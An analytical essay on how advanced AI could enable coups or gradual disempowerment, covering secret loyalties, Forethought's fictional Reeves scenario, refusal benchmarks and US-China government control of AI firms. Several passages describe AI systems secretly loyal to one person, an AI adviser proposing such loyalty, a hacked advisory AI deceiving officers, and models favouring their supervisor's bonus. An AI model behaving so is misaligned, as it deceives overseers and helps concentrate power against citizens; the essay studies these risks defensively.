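A dictator cannot personally arrest protesters, collect taxes and run power stations. Soldiers, officials and workers do these things, and they can refuse. Suppose a plot needs *k* people, and each complies with a chance of 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is

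0.9^*k*.

The chance is 59% for five people, 12% for 20 and 0.003% for 100. If machines that always obeyed did the work of 95 of the 100, the chance would rise to 59%.

By this arithmetic, large conspiracies should almost never work, yet about half of coups succeed. Naunihal Singh found that this is because soldiers do not decide independently. His book *Seizing Power* draws on data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with people who had taken part in coups. As The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains, people on the ground can hardly tell whether a coup is succeeding, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Each soldier therefore tries to do what the others will do. Game theorists call this a coordination game.

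A hundred officers might all dislike a planned coup, but each go along with it if they expect most of the others to. Nobody joins while they expect one another to stay loyal, but they all join if a radio broadcast convinces them that the army has already changed sides. The plot's chance of success is then the chance that the broadcast convinces them, which may be far higher than 0.003%.

This is why plotters seize radio stations and important buildings early. Singh calls it "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher, describes another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the top commanders together, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others must be in on it. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way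 against a majority that opposed the coup, if its members did not know how many others felt the same.

The success rate of about half covers only coups that somebody thought worth attempting, mostly in countries where people could imagine one working. According to Singh's figures, reported in Lawfare, the share of countries with at least one attempt in those 50 years ranged from 50% in Asia to 80% in sub-Saharan Africa. Established democracies rarely have military coups, because their soldiers expect one another to stay loyal to the constitution.

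Keeping power takes more people than seizing it, and bluffing works less well over time. Davidson cites a military government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because so much of society was dissatisfied with how it ran the country. A ruler with enough capable AI could use it to replace the people who stopped cooperating.

Copies of one AI model are even less independent than soldiers. If a hundred copies fill a hundred posts, and the model has a 90% chance of obeying a particular illegal order, the chance that all hundred obey is also close to 90%. If the model reliably refuses such orders, none of the copies will help the plotter. A decision that a hundred people used to make separately would depend on how one developer trained the model.

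### How AI could help someone seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at skills such as designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking, a level far beyond the AI of the time. They describe three factors that would make a coup more likely.

- *AI staff loyal to one leader.* Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that puts their orders first. They would have respectable reasons to ask for this. A head of state who commands the armed forces can argue that military robots should obey the commander, and in a crisis the army may put the robots into service before anyone has settled what they should do if an order is illegal.
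- *Secret loyalties.* An AI system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its declared holder but has a hidden disposition to serve somebody else. The head of an AI company would be in the best position to arrange this, though an official, an employee or a foreign spy might also try.
- *Exclusive access to powerful abilities.* A few executives or officials might have the use of far better AI than anyone else. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a human-level system. If only one person could direct them, that person would have a larger and more skilled staff than any government.

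Secret loyalties were still crude in 2025. Researchers had trained models to hide a goal until they could act on it, but this took a lot of technical work, and the deception was easy to discover. Forethought expects secret loyalties to become easier to hide once AI does most of the work of building AI, because few employees would be left to notice them. Outside inspectors might also have weaker AI than the company they were inspecting. A secretly loyal system could then help give its successors the same loyalty, until one of them ended up in an army or a government.

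The possible routes to power depend on who is attempting the coup:

| Who | Route | What the plotter needs |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Orders military AI to seize power | Weapons that put the leader's orders above the law |
| Head of state | Removes courts' and legislators' powers one by one | Loyal AI officials, and better political advice than opponents have |
| Senior officer | Hacks autonomous weapons and uses some of them | The best hacking AI, and weapons that share the same flaws |
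| Company leader | Calls on secretly loyal systems in the army | A contract to supply the army, and tests that miss the loyalty |
| Company leader | Builds a private force quickly and in secret | Automated factories, and a government that notices too late |

A head of state who removes checks on their power from within probably has the easiest task, because they start with legal authority and need little open violence. Davidson's best example is Venezuela, a healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Leaders who do this today depend on human supporters, so they have to justify each step, and some of their officials resign or talk to the press. With AI officials, they would have fewer people to persuade. Governments also often lack the staff to use all their powers, so AI officials could let leaders enforce existing laws much more thoroughly against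 opponents.

One of Forethought's fictional scenarios combines all three factors. In 2030 the US government merges advanced AI development into a single project and puts a scientist, Nathan Reeves, in charge. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will misuse superintelligence, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation has good enough technology to detect the secret loyalty, and the army adopts drones, tanks and communication networks built on the project's AI. When the president escalates a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves has robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

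Reeves starts out wanting to stop others from misusing the technology, not to become a dictator. A well-meaning holder of AGI might attempt a pivotal act for the same reason. The plot succeeds only because several safeguards fail together. The project has no serious rival, the army relies on one source of AI, and every test misses the same flaw.

### Objections and replies

Other holders of advanced AI could expose or resist a coup. Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had similar abilities. But it expects access to narrow as costs rise, as the leader's research speeds up, or if a government merges the projects. Access may also narrow inside each company, with executives using systems that employees and customers never see. Evidence up to late 2026 only partly supports this. No project has pulled far ahead of its rivals. But Anthropic's limited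 release of Claude Mythos showed that a developer can decide who gets its strongest model, though in that case many organisations got it.

Courts and armed forces also make it harder to seize power, particularly in old democracies. Courts rely on officials and soldiers to carry out their rulings. In the United States, Davidson notes, military personnel strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to as well. He argues that automation would remove this protection by replacing the people who provide it. He told AXRP that it might be legal under current law to program military robots simply to follow the president. Courts and legislators could change that before the robots arrive, while soldiers would still enforce their decision, but they would be much less able to change it afterwards.

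Armies may be slow to hand over weapons to AI, but Forethought argues that competition between states could speed this up. It also argues that a coup does not need a fully automated army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

That reply is weaker than it looks. In Singh's account, soldiers stand aside because they think other soldiers have changed sides. An officer who sees robots storm the parliament learns that somebody controls the robots, but has no reason to think other officers support the coup. Plotters would still have to persuade the humans, though AI might help them do it. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. The plotters hack it so that it tells all these officers at once that the coup has broad support and is already over.

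Some people accept all this but worry more about rogue AI. A human dictator would probably want at least some other people to survive, while an AI system with its own goals might not. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays about AI and ordinary people's power, argued similarly that uncontrollable superintelligence would "get rid of us", so there was little point in worrying about jobs. The series' writers replied that if this did not happen immediately, humans might still use AI to stage a coup, and it would be shameful if nobody had worked on the problem.

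Forethought argues that a human ruler could replace even close allies with AI and then act without any restraint, which could lead to atrocities, and that the regime might never end if it achieved lock-in. It doesn't claim that such a ruler would be worse than rogue AI. The two dangers can also occur together, if a plotter seizes power with AI that only pretends to be loyal and then loses control to it.

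Some remedies for one danger make the other worse, so it matters which is greater. Merging all AI development into one project could lower the risk from rogue AI by reducing racing and making the models harder to steal, but it would also create a position like Reeves's. Forethought recommends avoiding such a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

Finally, a leader who wanted to seize power could try to switch the safeguards off first. Forethought accepts that this might happen, but still expects safeguards to help. A government cannot on its own rewrite its contract with an AI supplier, and other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. Many leaders might also consider a coup only if they saw an easy opportunity. That is plausible for someone like Reeves, who decided on his plan only after he had replaced everyone who could have objected.

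### How citizens could lose power without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if nobody plotted to take it. Governments serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers has encouraged states to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police.

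AI could make each of these contributions less necessary. If AI did most of the work, governments could get most of their revenue by taxing the companies that owned the AI. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders and might stop a protest before it grew. AI could also draft and interpret laws, until people could no longer understand the legal system without its help. Governments would have reasons to allow this, because automation would save money and a state that kept people in these jobs might fall behind its rivals.

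Citizens would lose leverage over a government that no longer relied on their taxes. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue by taxing people's work and spending, and a general strike would halve those payments. The strike would cost it 40% of its revenue, so it has good reason to negotiate. If AI companies supplied 95% of the revenue and people only 5%, the same strike would cost the government 2.5%.

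*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) applies similar reasoning to companies as well as states. Both now invest in people because it pays. A company offers good wages to attract staff it needs, and a government that builds schools later collects more tax. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, both would earn more by spending that money on AI. Drago and Laine expect companies first to stop hiring beginners and then to lay off people at higher and higher levels.

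A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would solve the economic problem by making people depend on the state, which could then threaten to stop the payments. For a while, life might seem good, with less crime, better public services and higher incomes. People might still vote, but for politicians who relied on AI for advice on which laws to pass and how to write them. In the worst case, people could be unable to afford land, energy or food because AI companies would outbid them for the same resources.

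Kulveit and colleagues are partly concerned that AI systems themselves would end up in charge. If AI stayed obedient, the people who owned or commanded it would gain the power that citizens lost.

One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that these economic effects are weak and slow, and that a coup, propaganda or lobbying would probably do the damage first. Its authors replied that all three become easier as people's economic role shrinks. That seems right, because a general strike is one of the main ways to resist a coup, and it works only if the country needs the strikers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving while people still did a large share of the work, they would keep much of their bargaining power.

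Votes also give people power that does not depend on their work. Politicians in democracies compete for the support of retired people, for example. Votes protect citizens only as long as politicians who lose elections leave office, and today citizens can expect officials and soldiers to remove those who refuse.

### How far the comparison with oil states holds

Both works compare the future to "rentier states", which get much of their income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their people. Many of these countries are wealthy but have poor and powerless citizens, a pattern known as the "resource curse". Drago and Laine also support their explanation with older cases, such as 19th-century Peru, which earned so much from guano, a fertiliser made of bird droppings, that its government abolished other taxes and put off building a modern tax system.

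Norway is the best-known exception. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund, yet it remains one of the world's strongest democracies. It had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that comparing Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a common example of the curse, can't prove that good institutions protected Norway, because the two countries differ in too many other ways.

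Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a closer comparison. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s. Each kept the same authoritarian ruler for decades afterwards, and both later earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. Political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to whether rulers faced a serious threat of revolt. Those who did, including most Gulf monarchies, used public services to win support.

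These exceptions make it doubtful that AI wealth would impoverish people everywhere. An established democracy might manage AI wealth as Norway manages its oil wealth, if it set rules for sharing the money early enough. An authoritarian state is less likely to follow Oman, because AI surveillance and armed drones could remove the threat of revolt that made Oman's ruler generous. AI also differs from oil because it need not run out, and because it could replace the human workers, soldiers and officials that oil companies and oil states still need.

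On the other hand, AI might create so much wealth that a ruler could keep everyone comfortable with a tiny share of it. People might then live well even under a government that did not need them. But they would depend on its goodwill and have little means of protest if it changed its mind.

### Whether AI models refuse to help

In 2026 the main safeguard against such misuse was the rules that developers wrote for their own models. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic instructs its models not to help concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI instructs its models not to erode civic participation. Developers train their models to follow these rules, but training doesn't guarantee that the models will.

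Martorell and colleagues wrote 576 requests for help in shifting power and gave them to 24 models, half American and half Chinese. The models refused 3.1% of requests where the user wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5% where the user wanted someone else to lose power but would gain none, and 23.6% where the user wanted to take power from someone else. They refused 20.3% of a comparison set of awkward requests unrelated to power, such as requests for dark fiction.

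Models refused more often when more people would lose power, from 13.8% of requests to take it from an individual to 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. Martorell and colleagues found no such increase in the comparison set, so the models were apparently responding to the power grab itself. The models also refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent.

The models still helped with most attempts to take power from a society. However, the requests mentioned no illegal or harmful methods, so the results are weak evidence of how models would answer someone who openly planned a coup. People also often have good reasons for wanting power that somebody else holds, and refusing to help an opposition party win an election would be a poor way to protect democracy. The results cover only the first reply to a single message, from models that were not allowed to reason first.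 In a preliminary check of eight models, reasoning made refusals less common.

The differences between models are more worrying. Across all requests, including the comparison set, the most compliant model refused 1.3% on average and the strictest 35.2%, so a user can look for a model that will help. Even if every model refused 41.3% of the time, independently of the others, all five models a user tried would refuse only about 1% of the time.

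A would-be ruler would need help with propaganda, among other things. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models on tasks based on more than 2,100 real operations in which authoritarian states tried to influence opinion in other countries. Most models helped at least some of the time, and some invented details that made the original claims more harmful. The tests covered foreign propaganda, but a model that helps with that would probably also help a government mislead its own citizens.

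Models may also favour the person they report to without being instructed to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) asked eight models whether an imaginary company should cut an investment. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company reached a profit target, and in some trials the company would just miss it without cuts. The researchers told each model that it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor, and instructed it to be objective.

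When the bonus was at risk, models recommended cutting a further 8.1% of the investment's budget if they reported to the chief executive, 3.5% if they reported to the board and 4.3% if they reported to the auditor. The bonus made no detectable difference when the investment could not affect the profit target. In a follow-up with four models, the further cut was 12.2% if the bonus would go to the model's own supervisor and 4.2% if it would go to another executive.

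The effect was clear in only five of the eight models So and Imas tested, most of them small or already old in 2026, and the difference between reporting to the chief executive and to the auditor could be due to chance. Tilting a budget is also very different from helping with a coup. Still, the chief executive did not have to ask for special treatment. A head of state with many AI advisers might get the same treatment in thousands of small decisions, even if nobody built the advisers to be loyal.

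### Putting the law above the holder

Rules that a developer can change are a weak check on its own executives, who may also have access to internal AI versions with few restrictions. Forethought therefore proposes that AI in government, the armed forces and AI companies should follow the law even when the people who control it order otherwise. Military AI in 2025 carried out instructions, and its human operators were responsible for following the law.

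Unlike the system Friederich wants, this one would not need its own idea of a good society. But somebody would have to decide what the law required in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court each claimed to be acting legally. Forethought finds a problem with each of three answers. If AI followed the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, the writers would gain enormous power. If it obeyed a committee or a court, that body could stage a coup. If it interpreted the text for itself, a clever lawyer might find an unforeseen loophole. Forethought suggests testing systems on a huge number of strange and controversial cases before anyone relies on them.

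The law can also be the wrong standard, because a ruler who already controlled the legislature could legalise almost anything, and an AI police force would then enforce the new laws more strictly than human officers would. Giving an AI system a secret loyalty might not even be illegal. Forethought therefore adds narrower rules. Models should refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties, and no one person should command enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup. It more tentatively suggests that such weapons should never fire on citizens at home. This last rule is easier to apply than "follow the law", because a machine would not have to decide who the rightful president was. It would also leave any domestic uprising to human soldiers, who could refuse orders to suppress it.

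### Audits for secret loyalties

Rules and refusal tests offer little protection against a secretly loyal system, because it could behave perfectly until the person it really served gave the order. Forethought proposes that independent experts audit a model's inner workings, its training data and the code that produced it. It also wants companies to divide the work of building a model among several teams, and to record a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that others can check that nobody has altered it. These measures also have to work against senior executives, who are the most likely culprits.

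Forethought presents these as proposals and has no results on how often an audit would succeed. Several audits would be better than one if they were independent. If each had a 50% chance of finding a secret loyalty, three would have an 87.5% chance of finding it between them. But if all three relied on AI from the company under inspection, that AI might share the loyalty and hide it from all of them. Auditors also need to see the models a company uses internally, since a secret loyalty could start there.

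## Whether firms or governments end up in control

Audits and legal limits restrain the holder of an AI system only if someone else has the power to impose them. Private companies built the leading American systems of 2026, under the laws of a government that could give them orders or take them over. Whether firms or governments end up in control affects how many actors hold AGI, how hostile the race between countries becomes, and whether a chief executive or a head of state is better placed to abuse the technology.

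### Degrees of control

A party controls an AI system if it makes the main decisions about developing and deploying it, such as what to train, when to release it, and who may use it and for what. A government that makes at least half of these decisions is in control even if a company owns the chips and pays the engineers. Ordinary regulation does not give a government control, because the company still chooses what to build.

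Governments have many options between leaving a company alone and owning it:

| Degree of control | What the government does | Main legal power in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Informal monitoring | Asks a company to keep officials informed | None needed, but the company may refuse |
| Procurement terms | Sets conditions for what it buys and excludes suppliers it distrusts | Federal contract law, including two statutes on supply-chain risk |
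| Testing | Examines models before their release | Voluntary agreements with developers |
| Licensing | Forbids training or release without permission | A new act of Congress, like the one that covers nuclear reactors |
| Export orders | Stops a company from supplying technology to foreigners | The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
| Part ownership | Acquires shares, perhaps with special voting rights | Money and authority from Congress, as with the stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 |
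| Nationalisation | Takes over the whole company | An act of Congress, with compensation under the Fifth Amendment |

A measure higher in the table can be stronger than one below it. An export order can stop the release of a new model in a day, while a government that owns a tenth of the company's shares may have no say over the model. American export law also covers giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so an order can disrupt a company's work at home.

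The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other orders. It is much less clear that the president could use the act to make a company supply an AI model without limits on its use. A president also cannot seize a company just because there is an emergency. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

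### Predictions that governments will step in

Herd, who mainly fears that AGI will spread to too many people, expects governments to intervene. In *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (March 2025), he argues that states care intensely about their security, and that AGI would matter more than any earlier military technology except perhaps nuclear weapons. He expects national security officials to recognise this before politicians do. They would then want to control AGI at home and keep others from getting it.

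Herd thinks outright nationalisation would be too clumsy, especially if AGI arrives soon. He imagines a couple of officials visiting each leading company and asking, unofficially, to follow its progress. They mention that nobody wants the fuss of involving Congress or the president. The company agrees because a legal fight with the government would be foolish. By the time the government decides to give orders, the officials already know what is happening.

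The research organisation Convergence Analysis calls a more formal version of this "soft nationalisation". The companies stay private, but the government combines measures such as security rules and oversight until it has the control it wants. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a fuller takeover in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, probably with the companies as partners or contractors, because he could not believe that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence.

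The precedents Herd cites are mixed. By his account, the US government dramatically slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and moderately slowed that of missile technology, but failed to control cryptography. AI models are as easy to copy as cryptographic software, but governments can restrict the chips needed to train them more easily than the models themselves.

He also leaves open whether governments will act in time. Some of the AI safety researchers he has spoken to are certain they will, and others are certain they won't. If a government takes over its leading companies only after open-weight models have caught up, it will control only a few of the many holders.

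### How often governments controlled past inventions

Past inventions offer a rough check on these predictions. Bill Anderson-Samways compiled data on fewer than 30 important inventions between 1886 and 2023, including the computer and the first synthetic virus. The US government, alone or with others, controlled 28% of these inventions, if control means making at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment.

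| Inventions | Share under US government control |
|---|---|
| All | 28% |
| Made in peacetime | 19% |
| Made during a war or cold war | 35% |
| Less expensive | 24% |
| Cost the equivalent of over $1 billion today | 38% |

The US government has about a 30% chance of controlling the first AGI, allowing for AGI's probable high cost and the tense relations between the United States and China. The government did most of the work itself on the past inventions it controlled. Contractors completed only about 22% of them, so a government-controlled AGI project in which private companies did the work would be unusual by this record.

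There are so few cases that the 28% share is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 15% and 47%. Some of the labels are also questionable. The aeroplane counts as free of government control because the Wright brothers worked independently, but American aircraft makers worked largely for the government during the Second World War. The decoding of the human genome also counts as free of government control, although the US government started, directed and largely funded the Human Genome Project. Relabelling these two cases alone would raise the overall share to about 35%.

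It is also hard to say when an invention happens. By the standard applied to the aeroplane, AI is already a private invention, because its early researchers built neural networks with little government involvement. But the important question for AGI is who makes the decisions once the technology is powerful, and a government may take an interest only then. Thirty per cent is therefore a reasonable starting point, but how governments have recently treated AI companies should count for more. In 2026 the US government used its power over Anthropic in two quite different ways.

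### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

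In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Amodei offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it disagreed.

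According to the same court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the Pentagon held that it, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise, he would label it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

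These threats contradict each other, because the military should not force a company to supply products that endanger national security. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He wrote that decisions about how the military fights belonged to the commander-in-chief, and accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey the company's terms of service instead of the Constitution. Hegseth then told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with Anthropic, even those unrelated to their military work.

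The government applied the label under two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts on 9 March. The courts reached opposite results:

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| **Date of ruling** | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| **Law** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| **Source of the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
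| **Does the law require a bad motive?** | Yes | No |
| **Did the government retaliate for Anthropic's speech?** | Yes | No |
| **Result** | Label unlawful | Label lawful |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found almost no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product. The government based its entire rationale on a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after two of the three actions the memorandum was supposed to justify. It had also backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after the military had installed it. Its remaining argument was that officials could not trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin thought the Pentagon undermined this argument by continuing to pursue a contract with Anthropic after applying the label.

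The appeals court in Washington interpreted a broader law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that under this law, a supply-chain risk includes the chance that someone will "manipulate" how a product works. Two of the three judges held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. They had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but based their decision on what Anthropic did. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only hostile or deceptive acts because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". Under a broader reading, the government could label any contractor a supply-chain risk for enforcing a restriction officials disliked.

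Different wording explains why the courts disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is, but not why they disagreed about free speech. Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for its criticism. The appeals court attributed their actions to the failed contract talks, and pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years. Both explanations fit part of the record. The dispute was about a contract term, but a buyer who merely dislikes a supplier's terms does not need to stop other businesses from dealing with that supplier.

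Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, defends the Pentagon. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses. A commander does need to know that a system will work in the middle of an operation. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does not justify barring a company that makes parts for the army from using Claude in its accounts department.

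Seventeen former national security officials take the opposite view in a court filing. They warn that the appeals court's ruling would let any administration punish "any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also fear that developers will stop adopting safeguards if adopting one the Pentagon dislikes can get them excluded.

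The dispute is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against an earlier injunction in California was also still open in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

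For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work. Contractors have to comply only when a contracting officer instructs them in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The California court's injunction still blocks the wider ban, so other agencies can use Claude and military contractors can use it for other work.

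The Pentagon can refuse to buy Claude, but it did not gain control of the model. Anthropic still decides how to train it and which uses to allow. The ban did not ruin Anthropic, whose reported valuation later rose above $900 billion. Anthropic could keep Claude out of autonomous weapons but could not stop the Pentagon from building them with another company's AI. A company's refusal would matter much more if that company had the only AGI, but the government would then also have a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act or take the company over.

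### The export order of June 2026

The government's other move against Anthropic came much closer to control. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export order that took two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline. It lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic made commitments to the government.

In the Pentagon dispute, officials decided only what the government and its contractors would use. For 18 days in June, they controlled whether a company could offer its new models to customers at all, and they obtained concessions in return for letting it resume. That was a main deployment decision. The episode supports Herd's claim that existing laws give the government enough power to intervene, and contradicts the idea that officials would need years to pass new ones.

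But the government controlled only two models, for less than three weeks, and it did not run Anthropic's research or decide what the company would train next. Such an order is also a crude tool for managing risk, because it lets officials stop a model but doesn't give them the staff to judge whether the model is safe. Commitments a company makes to get an order lifted may also be less demanding, or less public, than conditions that a legislature has debated.

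### A voluntary accord

On 29 September, four days after the appeals court upheld its exclusion from Pentagon work, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers of protection. Each company would have:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons
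- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor

The Accord is one page long and voluntary. Trump described his approach as corporate "self-policing", and the text suggests only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". The companies choose and pay their own auditors, and a government that wanted to run AI development would be unlikely to start with that arrangement. But a company that publicly promised an audit and then skipped it could face questions from investors and perhaps a claim that it deceived consumers.

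On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, who negotiated with Amodei over the limits on Claude. The Force gives the White House no new legal power over the companies.

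Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. According to Reuters, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce by then how they will monitor their models' alignment and stop them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The wording on boards is weaker, since the companies "will aim" to have an independent committee meet by that date to review compliance.

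Outsiders can at least use these dates to check whether the companies have done what they promised. But a company could meet all of them with a mediocre auditor and low standards, because the signatories help set the standards. Crowell & Moring warn that the signatories' regular meetings to set standards, like the companies' public calls to slow down, may raise antitrust concerns.

The companies had asked for more than this in November, when they called for mandatory testing and Amodei proposed legal limits on capability. It is unusual for companies to want binding rules on themselves when the government prefers promises. Commercial motives aside, their request suggests that they doubt the Accord would hold back a company determined to race.

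The federal rules that bind AI companies mostly concern exports and government contracts. Since January 2026, Hegseth has required the Pentagon to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. A company can avoid the clause by giving up Pentagon work, but it cannot opt out of export controls. State laws require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois also requires safety audits. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover internal risk management and independent evaluation.

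At the end of 2026, companies could release a new frontier model without US government approval, but the government had shown that it could take one offline. Companies still made most of the main decisions. Their freedom to do so depended partly on officials choosing not to intervene, and officials had not said what would make them step in.

### How the Chinese state steers its AI companies

Private companies also build China's leading models, but the state has more ways to influence them. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to test models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and sets a minimum refusal rate of 95% for questions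 a model should not answer.

These rules mainly govern services offered to the public. The Interim Measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A company could therefore train a very capable model for its own research without the assessment, just as an American company could keep its best research model in-house.

Other laws give officials access to the companies themselves. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Under the Company Law, companies must provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate in them. The state sometimes also takes a small shareholding with special rights. In 2021 a state-backed investor acquired 1% of a key subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and a seat on the subsidiary's board.

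The Chinese state can block a service, demand information and influence appointments, and a company has little hope of beating the central government in court. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company suing over the military use of its model, as Anthropic did. But these powers don't necessarily mean that the state makes companies' everyday decisions. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), Jeffrey Ding pointed out that companies, laboratories, ministries and local governments all pursued their own interests within the national plan. Many Chinese companies also release their models' weights, which gives up much of the control that a government preparing for AGI might want to keep.

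In practice, China may differ from the United States mainly in how quickly the state could take over. If Beijing decided that AGI was close and vital to its security, Chinese officials would face fewer legal obstacles than American officials would. This gives Washington a reason to act early, because it may doubt that a Chinese company's promises are independent of the Chinese state. Beijing could have the same doubt about American companies after reading that the Commerce Department can take a model offline.

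### The case for public ownership

The simplest argument for public ownership is that nobody elected the heads of AI companies. If AGI is as powerful as its developers expect, decisions about it will affect everyone, and a democratic government has a better claim to make them than a few shareholders do. A single shareholder can even control a company, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, where he has held a majority of the votes since it went public.

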